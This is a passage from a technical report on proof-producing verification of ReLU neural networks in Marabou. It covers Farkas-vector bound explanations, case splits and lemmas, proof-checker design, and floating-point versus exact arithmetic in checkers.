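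f1 = b1        (row 4)      l'(f1) = 1
coef(e) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0)
f_l(f1) = f_l(b1) + coef(e) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0)

b2 = −2·f1     (row 2)      u'(b2) = −2
coef(e) = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
f_u(b2) = −2·f_l(f1) + coef(e) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0)
```

The second vector corresponds to adding rows 1 and 4, which gives x1 − x2 − f1 = 0, so f1 = x1 − x2 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1. This calculation uses only the input bounds from the query and no longer depends on the dynamic bound on b1.

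The solver copies numbers from one vector to another without linking the vectors. If it later finds a better lower bound for b1, f_l(b1) changes, but f_l(f1) stays the same and still proves f1 ≥ 1.

### Why the vectors stay correct

To get a bound on x_i from a vector f, we combine the original rows with the multipliers in f. The result is an equation c_1·x_1 + … + c_n·x_n = 0. Adding x_i to both sides gives

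x_i = (sum of c_k·x_k over all k ≠ i) + (c_i + 1)·x_i.

Let R_i(f) stand for the right side, which is the same as fᵀ·A·V + x_i. In any solution it equals x_i, so its largest value under the ground bounds is an upper bound for x_i and its smallest value is a lower bound. The claim is that, at every moment of the search and for every variable,

- the largest value of R_i(f_u(x_i)) is at most u'(x_i), and
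- the smallest value of R_i(f_l(x_i)) is at least l'(x_i).

The proof is by induction on the number of tightenings. Before the first tightening, every vector is zero, so every c_k is 0 and R_i is x_i, whose largest and smallest values are the ground bounds.

Now suppose that the claim holds and the solver tightens the upper bound of x_i. Substituting the update rule into R_i gives

```
R_i(f_u(x_i)) =   sum of r_j·f_u(x_j)ᵀ·A·V over all j with r_j > 0
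                + sum of r_j·f_l(x_j)ᵀ·A·V over all j with r_j < 0
                + (Σ r_j·x_j − x_i) + x_i
```

The −x_i from the row cancels the x_i that we added. Each remaining r_j·x_j joins the term with the same r_j, which leaves

```
R_i(f_u(x_i)) =   sum of r_j·R_j(f_u(x_j)) over all j with r_j > 0
                + sum of r_j·R_j(f_l(x_j)) over all j with r_j < 0
```

By assumption, R_j(f_u(x_j)) is at most u'(x_j), and R_j(f_l(x_j)) is at least l'(x_j). Multiplying by a negative r_j reverses the second inequality, so the total is at most the value interval propagation gave for u'(x_i). No other vector has changed. The argument for lower bounds is the same with the directions swapped.

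After a first tightening from ground bounds, c_i is −1, so c_i + 1 is 0 and x_i disappears from the right side. It can reappear there later if the bound on some x_j comes from a row that contains x_i. The induction covers this case because it doesn't depend on which variables R_j contains, but the checker must include the term (c_i + 1) · x_i. When the checker calculates an upper bound, it must use u(x_i) if c_i + 1 is positive and l(x_i) if c_i + 1 is negative.

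A small system shows this happening. Let p and q both lie between 0 and 8, with the rows

```
row 1:   0.5·p − q = 0
row 2:   q − p     = 0
```

Row 1 gives q ≤ 4 with the vector (1, 0). Row 2 then gives p ≤ 4 with the vector (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). Adding the two rows gives −0.5·p = 0, so c_p + 1 = 0.5 and the equation for p is p = 0.5·p. Applying the ground bound p ≤ 8 to the right side proves p ≤ 4.

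Another round of propagation gives p ≤ 2 with the vector (1.5, 1.5), the next gives p ≤ 1 with (1.75, 1.75), and so on. Each round halves the bound, so it never reaches 0, although the vector (2, 2) would prove p ≤ 0 immediately. A solver therefore has to stop propagating at some point. Even after a thousand rounds, the explanation for p would still be only two numbers, whereas a log with one proof per tightening would grow with every tightening.

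A vector can also prove a tighter bound than the one the solver derived. Suppose g = x + z and h = g − x, with x and z both between 0 and 1. Propagation gives g ≤ 2 and then h ≤ 2 − 0 = 2. In the combined row, x cancels, leaving h = z, so the vector for h proves h ≤ 1. This is why the claim above uses "at most" instead of "equal to".

### From two bounds to one contradiction

Suppose the solver finds a variable whose lower bound has passed its upper bound, so l'(x_i) > u'(x_i). The Farkas vector for the leaf is the difference

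w = f_u(x_i) − f_l(x_i).

When we subtract, the x_i that each R_i contains cancels, and we get

wᵀ·A·V = R_i(f_u(x_i)) − R_i(f_l(x_i)) ≤ u'(x_i) − l'(x_i) < 0

for every V within the ground bounds.

In the example, b2 ≤ −2 contradicts b2 ≥ 0. The lower bound comes from the split, so f_l(b2) is zero and w = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). This is the same vector obtained from a failing simplex row and checked in the previous section. If the first ReLU is inactive instead, b1 ≤ 0 is a ground bound, so its vector is zero. Subtracting f_l(b1) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) from it gives w = (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the first proof in that section.

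A failing simplex row also implies a pair of contradictory bounds, so the solver handles it the same way. It applies the update rule once more, using this row, and subtracts the two bounds' vectors to get w. The only exception is when both contradictory bounds are ground bounds. Their vectors are zero, which makes w zero too, so the proof stores the variable's name.

A vector built this way can contain more rows than necessary. The solver may use a weak bound on a variable early on, explained by one set of rows, and later a stronger bound on the same variable, explained by other rows. If w includes both sets, replacing the weak bound with the strong one might make the first set unnecessary. When a failing row contradicts only ground bounds, this redundancy cannot occur, because the row's constraints always form an irreducible set.

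### What the vectors cost during the search

With n variables and m rows there are 2·n vectors of m numbers each, so the memory needed is O(n·m), however many tightenings the solver makes. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU has two variables, b and f, so there are 5 + 600 + 5 = 610 variables. There is one row for each ReLU input and one for each output, which makes 305. At 8 bytes per number, the vectors take

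2 × 610 × 305 × 8 ≈ 3 million bytes, or about 3 MB.

The 300 auxiliary variables also add 300 rows, bringing the total memory to 2 × 910 × 605 × 8 bytes, or about 9 MB. Storing one vector per tightening would use more than this after 1,820 tightenings. These figures cover only the solver's working memory, and the finished proof takes additional space.

Updating a bound's proof vector can take far more arithmetic than updating the bound itself. With 910 variables and 605 rows, 305 variables are non-basic, so a row can have up to 305 terms on its right side. Calculating the new bound takes at most 305 multiplications, but calculating its vector can take 305 × 605, or about 185,000, because each term contributes a vector of 605 entries. Many updates should take far fewer, since terms with a zero vector or a zero coefficient can be skipped.

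Rounding errors also build up, because every update starts from vectors that already contain them. A slightly wrong vector usually still works as a proof, but after a long chain of updates, the error might be large enough to invalidate a contradiction with a very small margin.

### What changes at each step, and what the solver restores

Pivots and changes to the assignment don't affect any bound, so on their own they leave the vectors valid:

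| Step | Bounds | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | No change | No change, but the rows and their multipliers are new |
| New assignment | No change | No change |
| Tightening of u'(x_i) | u'(x_i) | f_u(x_i) |
| Case split | Ground bounds of the chosen phase | Zero for those bounds, inherited for the rest |
| Backtracking | Back to their values before the split | Back to their values before the split |

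New tableau rows can give new bounds, and Isac and colleagues' solver updates the vectors in every simplex iteration that changes the tableau. Wu and colleagues report that a class named *BoundExplainer* constructs and updates these vectors in Marabou 2.0.

The vectors a subquery inherits remain valid deeper in the tree, because a split only tightens ground bounds, and tightening a ground bound never raises the upper bound a vector proves. In an example from Isac and colleagues, a vector proves y ≤ u(x) − l(z) = 4 − 1 = 3. If a split lowers u(x) to 2, the same vector proves y ≤ 1.

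Backtracking loosens the ground bounds, so a vector from deeper in the tree may no longer prove the bound it belongs to. The solver must therefore restore each bound and its vector together. Dutertre and de Moura put the old value of a bound on a stack before overwriting it, and a proof-producing solver can save the old vector in the same way. Copying all the vectors at every split would be simpler, but at 9 MB a copy, a branch 30 splits deep would need about 270 MB. Marabou 2.0 keeps its bounds and ReLU phases in data structures that automatically save and restore their contents as the search moves up and down the tree, an idea that Wu and colleagues took from the SMT solver CVC4.

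When the solver backtracks, it can leave the tableau as it was after the last pivot. In the 2022 proofs, the solver also had to remove the row it had added for an active phase. If that was row 4, a vector that used it, such as (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), then referred to an equation that no longer existed.

With auxiliary variables, row 4 is permanent, but the bound on a1 still changes. While the first ReLU is active, a1 ≤ 0, and the vector (1, 0, 0, −1, 0) gives f1 = x1 − x2 + a1 ≤ 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. After the solver backtracks to the root, a1 can be as large as 10, so the same vector gives only f1 ≤ 14. That is weaker than the query's bound f1 ≤ 5, so the solver must restore the bound of 5 and the zero vector.

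The bound f1 ≤ 4 also holds at the root, because f1 = ReLU(b1) and b1 ≤ 4. No Farkas vector can prove it there, since the equations and bounds alone allow f1 = 5, for example with b1 = 1 and a1 = 4. To use this bound at the root, the solver needs a proof step that refers to the ReLU constraint.

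## How do ReLU splits and ReLU deductions enter the proof?

A solver can use a ReLU constraint to deduce a bound, such as f1 ≤ 4 at the root of the running example, while leaving the ReLU's phase open. It can also split on the ReLU and handle each phase separately. Neither step can be justified by summing tableau rows, so the proof has to record splits as branches of the proof tree and deductions as lemmas in its nodes.

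### What a split adds

The tree starts with only a root node, which represents the original query. At that point, every ground bound comes from the query and every Farkas vector is zero. Wu and colleagues describe how Marabou 2.0 builds the rest during the search, adding nodes whenever the solver splits and generating a proof vector whenever it learns a lemma or closes a leaf.

A split gives a node two children, one for each phase of the chosen ReLU:

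| Child | Added in the 2022 proofs | Added with the auxiliary variable a = f − b |
|---|---|---|
| Active | b ≥ 0 and a new row f = b | b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0 |
| Inactive | b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0 | b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0 |

These additions need no proof, because they are the assumptions that define the two cases. In any solution of the parent, b is at least 0 or at most 0, so that solution also solves at least one child. Therefore, if both children are UNSAT, the parent is too. Applying this argument from the leaves upwards proves that the original query is UNSAT.

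With the auxiliary variable, the bound on b is redundant, because b = f − a ≥ 0 − 0 = 0 in the active child and b = f − a ≤ 0 − 0 = 0 in the inactive child. Adding the bound anyway makes it a ground bound, so later vectors can use it without including the row that links f, b and a.

### What a child inherits

The bounds that a split adds become ground bounds in the child. A ground bound needs no explanation, so the solver resets its Farkas vector to zero. It resets f_l(b) and f_u(a) in the active child, and f_u(b) and f_u(f) in the inactive child. Each child inherits all the other dynamic bounds and their vectors from the parent.

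Resetting a vector never discards the explanation of a better bound than the one from the split, because the solver splits only on ReLUs whose phase is still open. For such a ReLU, the lower bound of b is negative and the upper bound is positive, so both b ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 are improvements. The bounds a ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0 are as tight as they can be without contradicting a ≥ 0 and f ≥ 0.

The inherited vectors still refer to ground bounds, some of which have just changed. These changes can only strengthen the bound that a vector proves, as in the previous section, where the same vector first proved y ≤ 3 and then y ≤ 1. If the solver still has the weaker bound on record, the vector proves a stronger bound than necessary.

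In the 2022 format, an inherited vector also needs a new entry when the active phase adds a row. The entry is 0 because the vector did not use that row. For example, (1, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). With auxiliary variables, the number of rows never changes, so all vectors in the tree have the same length.

### A tree with three leaves

The running example has three rows in the 2022 format before any split: x1 − x2 − b1 = 0, −b2 − 2·f1 = 0 and f2 − y = 0. If the solver splits on the first ReLU and then on the second, it gets the tree that Isac and colleagues use as their illustration:

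```
query
|
|-- first ReLU inactive: b1 ≤ 0, f1 ≤ 0
|       leaf: (−1, 0, 0)
|
|-- first ReLU active: b1 ≥ 0, new row 4: b1 − f1 = 0
    |
    |-- second ReLU inactive: b2 ≤ 0, f2 ≤ 0
    |       leaf: f2
    |
    |-- second ReLU active: b2 ≥ 0, new row 5: b2 − f2 = 0
            leaf: (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0)
```

The first leaf contains the vector from the start of the second section. It has only three entries here because this part of the tree has only three rows.

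The solver splits again at the active child because its linear constraints still allow the simplex assignment from the first section. In the inactive leaf, f2 ≤ 0 contradicts f2 ≥ 0.25, and the proof stores only the name f2. The active leaf contains the vector that the previous section built from three tightenings.

The tree in the 2022 paper has the same leaves, but the query there did not need a split. With that query's extra bound b1 ≤ 0.5, the vector (−1, 0, 0) would have refuted it at the root. With the looser bounds used here, the linear constraints have a solution at the root, so any proof without lemmas needs at least one split.

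### The same query with one split

One split is also enough if the tableau contains the auxiliary variables, with f1 − b1 − a1 = 0 as row 4 and f2 − b2 − a2 = 0 as row 5, and the solver splits on the second ReLU first. The inactive leaf again contains the name f2. In the active leaf, the vector (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0) from the second section shows that −2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2·a1 − b2, which must be 0, is at most −2. This contradiction holds in both phases of the first ReLU, so the proof doesn't have to split on that ReLU.

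In the three-leaf tree, the solver derived b2 ≤ −2 from f1 ≥ 1, which it obtained using the row b1 − f1 = 0. That row exists only after the first ReLU becomes active. Row 4, which contains the auxiliary variable a1, is present from the start, so it gives f1 = b1 + a1 ≥ 1 + 0 at the root.

The smaller tree is only partly due to the new encoding; the order of the splits and the rows that simplex happens to reach also matter. Even in the 2022 format, a solver that split only on the second ReLU could close the active leaf with the two-row combination from the second section, which needs no row for the first ReLU.

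### Five deductions from a ReLU

A solver can often avoid a split by deducing a bound on one side of a ReLU from a bound on the other. Isac and colleagues supported five rules for such deductions in 2022. Each rule takes a current bound, dynamic or ground, and applies only if it gives a tighter bound than the solver already has.

| If | then | With a = f − b ≥ 0 in the tableau |
|---|---|---|
| l(b) > 0 | f ≥ l(b) | follows linearly |
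| u(f) has any value | b ≤ u(f) | follows linearly |
| l(f) > 0 | b ≥ l(f) | needs the ReLU |
| u(b) ≤ 0 | f ≤ 0 | needs the ReLU |
| u(b) > 0 | f ≤ u(b) | needs the ReLU |

In the 2022 format, no equation connects b and f until a split makes the ReLU active, so all five deductions must be lemmas before then. The paper's example starts with b ≤ 7 and f ≤ 7. The solver then finds f ≤ 5, deduces b ≤ 5, and stores the deduction as a lemma.

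The auxiliary variable turns this into ordinary interval propagation, since b = f − a ≤ 5 − 0 = 5. The vector update rule applies unchanged. For the first ReLU, f_u(b1) becomes f_u(f1) + (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Similarly, f = b + a gives f ≥ l(b), and f_l(f1) becomes f_l(b1) + (0, 0, 0, −1, 0). In their 2025 paper on proof minimisation, Isac and colleagues still present the step from f ≤ 5 to b ≤ 5 as a lemma, although the queries in that paper contain the auxiliary variables. The lemma is correct, but a Farkas vector could replace it.

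The two linear rules use only f ≥ b, whereas the remaining three need the ReLU constraint itself. On a plot with b on the horizontal axis and f on the vertical axis, the bounds a ≥ 0 (which means f ≥ b) and f ≥ 0 put the point (b, f) on or above the graph of the ReLU. The three remaining rules rely on the point not being above the graph, and only the ReLU constraint guarantees that.

A Farkas vector can prove a bound only if every solution of the linear constraints satisfies it. So one solution that breaks the bound is enough to show that no vector exists, and the running example has such a solution for each of the three rules:

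- **b ≥ l(f) when l(f) is positive.** The query has f2 ≥ 0.25, so the rule gives b2 ≥ 0.25. But the assignment that simplex found in the first section has f2 = 0.25, b2 = −4 and a2 = 4.25, and it satisfies every row and every bound. A positive output rules out a negative input only because the inactive phase would make the output 0.
- **f ≤ 0 when u(b) is not positive.** Row 2 gives b2 ≤ 0, so the rule gives f2 ≤ 0. The same assignment has b2 = −4 and f2 = 0.25. Row 5 alone gives only f2 = b2 + a2 ≤ 0 + 10.5.
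- **f ≤ u(b) when u(b) is positive.** Row 1 gives b1 ≤ 4, so the rule gives f1 ≤ 4. But the previous section's solution with b1 = 1, a1 = 4 and f1 = 5 breaks this bound.

A solver can also deduce bounds on the auxiliary variable a = f − b. If f = ReLU(b), then a is 0 when b ≥ 0 and −b when b < 0. So b ≥ 0 implies a ≤ 0, and a negative lower bound l(b) on b implies a ≤ −l(b). Neither bound follows from the linear constraints, for the same reason as before.

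This gives a second way to prove f1 ≤ 4 at the root. Row 1 implies b1 ≥ 1, so the ReLU must be active and a1 ≤ 0. The vector (1, 0, 0, −1, 0), which worked only inside the active child in the previous section, then also works at the root. The deduction in effect gives the root the same bounds that a split would have given the active child, without creating an inactive child that needs its own proof.

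### What a lemma contains

A deduction that needs the ReLU enters the proof as a *bound-tightening lemma*. The lemma for f2 ≤ 0 in the running example looks like this:

```
causing bound:   b2 ≤ 0
Farkas vector:   (0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
rule:            if u(b) ≤ 0, then f ≤ 0
derived bound:   f2 ≤ 0
```

The deduction starts from the causing bound, which the Farkas vector proves from the ground bounds. Here the vector selects row 2, which gives b2 = −2·f1 ≤ 0. The rule then derives the new bound from the causing bound. The solver and the proof checker must use the same list of permitted rules, fixed in advance, because the rule is the only part of the lemma that row calculations can't confirm.

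Once the solver stores the lemma, the derived bound becomes a ground bound, and the solver resets the bound's vector to zero, as it does for a bound from a split. The solver can then use f2 ≤ 0 in all later vectors without explaining it again. Older vectors stay valid because the lemma has only tightened a ground bound.

The terms vary between papers. The paper on PICID uses "causing bound" and "derived bound", while the 2025 paper on proof minimisation calls these a "ground bound" and a "learned bound". Elsewhere, and throughout this report, "ground bound" instead means a bound that Farkas vectors may use without further proof. A causing bound is often not ground in this sense, which is why it needs a vector.

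The signs of the vectors can also be confusing. In the PICID paper's example, a lemma at the root concerns the neuron with input b2 = 2·i2 + i3, where i2 and i3 are between 0 and 1. The lemma derives the bound a2 ≤ 0 from the causing bound b2 ≥ 0. Under the convention of the previous section, the vector for b2 ≥ 0 would be (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), since row 2 is 2·i2 + i3 − b2 = 0. Isac and colleagues give it as (0, −1, 0, 0, 0), which corresponds to −2·i2 − i3 + b2 = 0. If b2 were negative, the left side would be negative too, so this vector refutes b2 < 0. The two versions are equivalent. For an upper bound, the same vector proves the bound and refutes its opposite, while for a lower bound the sign changes between these two uses.

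The order of the lemmas matters because a Farkas vector does not record which ground bounds were available when the solver made it. In the active child of the first ReLU in the 2022 format, row 4 is b1 − f1 = 0. Suppose a proposed lemma has the causing bound b1 ≤ 0 and the derived bound f1 ≤ 0. The vector (0, 0, 0, −1) turns row 4 into b1 = f1, which proves b1 ≤ 0 if f1 ≤ 0 is already a ground bound, but f1 ≤ 0 is what the lemma is supposed to establish. Accepting this circular argument would prove a false bound, since the input x1 = 2, x2 = 0 gives f1 = 2. A lemma's vector may therefore use only ground bounds that were in place before the lemma. For this reason, Isac and colleagues number the lemmas chronologically and trace each one back only to lemmas with lower numbers.

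### A proof with no split

With the lemma f2 ≤ 0, the running example needs no split. The query requires f2 ≥ 0.25, so the two ground bounds on f2 contradict each other at the root. The proof tree is a single node containing the lemma and the name f2, and its only Farkas vector has one nonzero entry. This proof is close to the one-line argument for human readers in the first section.

The solver could also have started from the other side of the ReLU, with the bound f2 ≥ 0.25. This causing bound has a zero vector because it comes from the query, and it implies b2 ≥ 0.25. The vector (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) then refutes the root, because −2·f1 − b2 is at most −2·0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The lemma is trivial to check in this case, and the row is used in the final contradiction instead.

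A solver can also learn a lemma that doesn't help. In the PICID example, the query requires the output o = f2 − f1 to be at most −2. The proof in the paper learns a2 ≤ 0 at the root, splits on the first ReLU, and refutes both leaves without using the lemma. The lemma f1 ≤ 1, which follows from the first neuron's bound b1 = i1 − i2 ≤ 1, would have made the split unnecessary. Multiplying the output row by −1 gives −f2 + f1 + o = 0, whose left side is at most 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, so the equation cannot hold. The size of a proof therefore depends a good deal on which deductions the solver makes, and a later section describes how to remove the useless ones.

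### Where a lemma holds

Lemmas can't replace splits altogether. Each rule concerns one ReLU and one bound, and sometimes none of them gives anything new. Consider a network that computes |x1| + |x2| with four hidden neurons:

```
p1 = ReLU(x1)      n1 = ReLU(−x1)
p2 = ReLU(x2)      n2 = ReLU(−x2)
y  = p1 + n1 + p2 + n2
```

Both inputs are between −1 and 1, so each hidden neuron has an output between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. A query for y ≥ 2.5 is therefore UNSAT. But the linear constraints have a solution with x1 = x2 = 0 and all four hidden outputs at 0.625, and neither interval propagation nor the five rules can tighten any bound on the inputs, the hidden outputs or y, so the solver has to split.

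Suppose it splits on p1. In the active child, x1 ≥ 0, and the solver can now learn three lemmas:

1. The input of n1 is −x1 ≤ 0, so n1 ≤ 0.
2. Now p2 = y − p1 − n1 − n2 ≥ 2.5 − 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.5, so x2 ≥ 0.5.
3. The input of n2 is −x2 ≤ −0.5, so n2 ≤ 0.

This makes y at most 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. Without the lemmas, the child's linear constraints would still have a solution, and the solver would have to split again.

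The first lemma holds only in this child, where the solver learned it, and in the child's descendants, because its causing bound depends on x1 ≥ 0, which comes from the split. It can fail elsewhere, for example when x1 = −1 and so n1 = 1. The second lemma uses the first, so it holds only at the same nodes, even though it concerns a different input.

In the inactive child, the split sets p1 ≤ 0. The solver gets p2 ≥ 2.5 − 0 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 and deduces x2 ≥ 0.5 and n2 ≤ 0, as in the other child. These bounds need new lemmas because their Farkas vectors use p1 ≤ 0 instead of n1 ≤ 0. The complete proof has one split, two leaves and five lemmas. A proof that used only splits would need at least four leaves.

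When the solver backtracks out of a child, it removes the bounds from the split and those derived by that child's lemmas. A lemma from the root remains after every backtrack, so the solver has to prove it only once for the whole tree. This is a reason to make as many deductions as possible before the first split, although each one takes up space even if no leaf uses it.

### Other piecewise-linear functions

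Any function with finitely many linear pieces fits the same scheme, with one child per piece. Isac and colleagues give max-pooling, absolute value and sign as examples. A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of its inputs, and Wu and colleagues show how to encode one with two inputs, y = max(x1, x2). They add two auxiliary variables,

a1 = y − x1 ≥ 0 and a2 = y − x2 ≥ 0,

and split into a1 ≤ 0, where y = x1, and a2 ≤ 0, where y = x2. As with the ReLU, a split changes only bounds. It doesn't have to add x1 ≥ x2 in the first case, because y = x1 and y ≥ x2 already imply it. For k inputs, the same idea needs k auxiliary variables and gives up to k children.

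The deductions divide in the same way. The auxiliary variables make y ≥ l(x1) and x1 ≤ u(y) linear, but an upper bound on y needs the max constraint itself. For example, if x1 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ 5, then y ≤ 5. This lemma has two causing bounds, each with its own Farkas vector. The 2022 format allows this because a lemma's proof can contain a vector for every bound the deduction used.

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope s instead of replacing them with 0. It equals max(b, s·b), so it can use the max encoding with the auxiliary variables f − b and f − s·b. An ordinary ReLU is the case s = 0, where the second variable is f itself, so a ReLU needs only one auxiliary variable. The rule that gives f ≤ 0 when u(b) ≤ 0 becomes f ≤ s·u(b), and the checker's list of rules must include this new rule.

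Marabou has produced proofs for such networks. For their 2025 paper on proof minimisation, Isac and colleagues trained a wine classifier with 64 ReLU, 32 leaky ReLU and 16 max-pooling neurons, and ran 177 robustness queries on it. Without minimisation, proof-producing Marabou found 163 of them to be UNSAT. PICID handles only ReLUs so far, though its developers consider it straightforward to extend to other piecewise-linear functions.

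Sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere, so no finite number of splits can make them linear. A proof for these functions would need rules that enclose the curve between straight lines, which the 2022 paper leaves to future work.

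## What does the checker do, and what does an accepted proof establish?

The proof checker receives the query and the proof tree. It visits each node once and does not repeat the solver's search. The tableau and the ReLU constraints stay the same throughout, so the checker only needs to track a lower and an upper bound for each variable.

It first compares the constraints at the root with the query. If they differed, every later step could be correct and the proof would still be about a different property. In the running example, a root with x1 between 2 and 2.5 would say nothing about inputs with x1 = 2.8. (Marabou simplifies a query before it starts recording a proof, so the checker sees only the simplified query, a gap that a later section covers.)

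The checker then traverses the tree depth first, finishing one child and everything below it before it turns to the other. Isac and colleagues describe the steps in words. With auxiliary variables, they amount to this procedure, which starts at the root with the query's bounds:

```
check(node, l, u):
    for each lemma in the node, in order:
        compute the bound that its Farkas vector proves under l and u
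        reject if that bound is weaker than the causing bound
        reject if no permitted rule for a ReLU in the query
            leads from the causing bound to the derived bound
        tighten l or u to the derived bound

    if the node is a leaf:
        containing a variable name x:   accept if l(x) > u(x)
        containing a Farkas vector w:   accept if U(w) < 0

    otherwise:
        reject if the split is not on a ReLU (b, f, a) in the query
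        reject if the child for either phase is missing
        check the inactive child with b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0 added
        check the active child with b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0 added
        accept if both children pass
```

In the 2022 format, the checker also has to add the row f = b when it enters an active child.

### Checking the running example

The shortest proof for the running example has a single node, which contains the lemma f2 ≤ 0 and the name f2. The checker goes through it in three steps:

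1. The lemma's vector (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) selects row 2, −2·f1 − b2 = 0. Adding b2 to both sides gives b2 = −2·f1. Since f1 ≥ 0, the largest possible value is 0, so the causing bound b2 ≤ 0 holds.
2. The query contains f2 = ReLU(b2), and a permitted rule gives f ≤ 0 when u(b) ≤ 0. The checker sets u(f2) to 0.
3. The leaf names f2. Its lower bound is 0.25 and its upper bound is now 0, so the checker accepts.

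The lemma would fail with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) instead. Row 1 gives b2 = x1 − x2 − b1 + b2, which can be as large as 3 + 1 + 5 + 10 = 19, so it doesn't prove b2 ≤ 0.

The checker must also accept a vector that proves a stronger bound than the causing bound the solver recorded. This sometimes happens, and a checker that required equality would then reject a correct lemma.

The checker evaluates the vector before it adopts the derived bound, which rules out circular lemmas like the one in the previous section.

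The tests on splits matter as much as the arithmetic. Suppose a tree splits on the first ReLU but contains only the inactive child. The vector in that leaf, (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0), is valid. But b1 is at least 1 for every input in the box, so the first ReLU is always active and the leaf covers none of the network's behaviour. The checker must also reject a split that pairs b1 with f2, because no ReLU in the query connects those two variables and some solutions might fit neither child.

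### Why acceptance implies UNSAT

If the checker accepts a node with bounds l and u, then no V satisfies A·V = 0, l ≤ V ≤ u and all the ReLU constraints. The proof is by induction from the leaves upwards. Suppose the checker accepts a node but some V satisfies all these constraints.

**Lemmas.** V is within the bounds that the checker uses to evaluate the first lemma's vector. V also satisfies any equation that such a vector gives for the variable in the causing bound, so V satisfies the causing bound. The rule holds for any b and f with f = ReLU(b), so V also satisfies the derived bound. V therefore stays within the bounds after the checker tightens them, and the same argument works for the next lemma.

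If a leaf contains a variable x, V would have to assign x a value of at least l(x) and at most u(x), which is impossible when l(x) > u(x). If the leaf contains a vector w with U(w) < 0, the Farkas lemma rules out V.

**Splits.** As the previous section showed, V also satisfies the bounds of at least one child. The checker has accepted both children, so by the induction hypothesis neither has a solution.

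Each case ends in a contradiction, so no such V exists. Applied to the root, the claim means that the query is UNSAT.

The argument does not depend on simplex or any other solver. It also holds for vectors that someone guessed, or that an attacker wrote to mislead the user.

A rejected proof doesn't mean the query is SAT. A leaf with the zero vector always fails the check because U(w) = 0, even if the query is UNSAT and another vector would prove it. The checker can report which node failed, so the user knows where to look.

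### How much work is one vector?

To evaluate a vector, the checker adds up multiples of the tableau's rows and then multiplies each resulting coefficient by a bound. The ACAS Xu tableau has 605 rows and 910 columns, but only roughly 14,000 of its 550,000 or so entries are nonzero. About 13,000 of those are the network's weights, since its 300 ReLUs form six layers of 50. Adding up the rows takes at most one multiplication per nonzero entry, and the bounds take up to 910 more, so one vector takes at most about 15,000 multiplications.

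One of the ACAS Xu properties needed about 37,000 splits per network, so each tree has about as many leaves. Checking the leaves' vectors would take about 560 million multiplications per tree, probably a few seconds on one processor core. Lemmas add to this because each has its own vector.

A solver does far more work to find the vectors than the checker does to check them. A single pivot can change every coefficient in the tableau, which takes up to 185,000 multiplications, and a long run includes many pivots. The checker doesn't need to pivot because w already gives the combination of the original rows that the solver found by pivoting.

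The checker doesn't pivot, so it also doesn't divide. To pivot x_i with x_j, simplex solves the row x_i = Σ c_k·x_k for x_j, which means dividing the row by c_j. If c_j is 10⁻⁸, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ in another coefficient grows to 10⁻⁸. The checker only multiplies, adds and compares, which Isac and colleagues mention as a reason why checking is numerically more stable than solving.

### What the native checker leaves to trust

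Marabou comes with its own checker, which is written in C++, like the solver, and uses floating-point numbers. Isac and colleagues propose to treat the checker as trusted code, meaning that the user relies on it without a proof that it is correct. This leaves much less code to trust than the whole of Marabou, but even a short checker can contain a serious bug.

For example, a checker might store the bounds in one shared list and change them as it moves through the tree. After checking the inactive child of the second ReLU, it has to undo f2 ≤ 0. If it didn't, the leftover bound would contradict the query's bound f2 ≥ 0.25 in the active child too. The checker would then accept a leaf naming f2 there, regardless of the rest of the network. Tests on correct proofs would miss this bug, because it makes the checker accept proofs it should reject.

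Rounding is the other concern. A double-precision number has about 16 significant digits, so adding a very small number to a large one can have no effect. The sign of U(w) decides whether the checker accepts a leaf, and when U(w) is close to 0 the sign can come out wrong in both directions:

| Terms, added from left to right | Exact sum | Floating-point sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −10⁻¹⁶, 1 | −10⁻¹⁶ | 0 | rejects a valid vector |
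| 1, 10⁻¹⁶, −1, −0.5·10⁻¹⁶ | 0.5·10⁻¹⁶ | −0.5·10⁻¹⁶ | accepts an invalid vector |

If the checker rejects a valid vector, the user gets a warning and can have an exact solver work on that leaf again, as Isac and colleagues did for 77 leaves in their first experiments. It is much worse for the checker to accept an invalid vector, because the user gets no warning and may believe a false UNSAT.

This can only happen when the margin is tiny. If a sum has about 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 1,000, the standard error bound limits the rounding error to about 10⁻¹⁰. The vector (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0) in the running example has a margin of 2, which is far too large for rounding to matter. A floating-point checker could guard against rounding errors by requiring U(w) to be below, say, −10⁻⁶ instead of 0, but it would then reject some valid vectors.

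Exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors. Every finite floating-point number is an integer multiplied by a power of two, so a checker can convert the query and the vectors into fractions without loss. Sums and products of these fractions have the same form, so the checker can compute them exactly too, but the numbers get longer, which slows the calculation.

The solver can go on using floating-point numbers, since a slightly inaccurate w is still a proof if its exact U(w) is negative.

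Even an exact checker can check a proof only against the numbers it reads. The decimal 0.1, for example, has no exact floating-point equivalent. If the solver converts a bound of 0.1 to floating point before writing the query, the proof is about the nearest floating-point number, which is about 5.6·10⁻¹⁸ larger.

### A checker in Imandra

Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Its programs are written in a subset of the functional language OCaml, and its real numbers have unlimited precision. Users can prove theorems about the same code they run, which avoids the risk of proving something about a mathematical model that the program doesn't match.

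In 2023, the Imandra checker existed as a program but had no correctness proof yet. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, had proved some facts about linear algebra, such as that scaling a vector scales its dot products by the same factor. They compared the program with the C++ checker on five ACAS Xu proofs, using two ways of storing vectors, ordinary lists and sparse vectors:

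| Checker | Checks lemmas | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | yes | 2.6 to 15.1 s |
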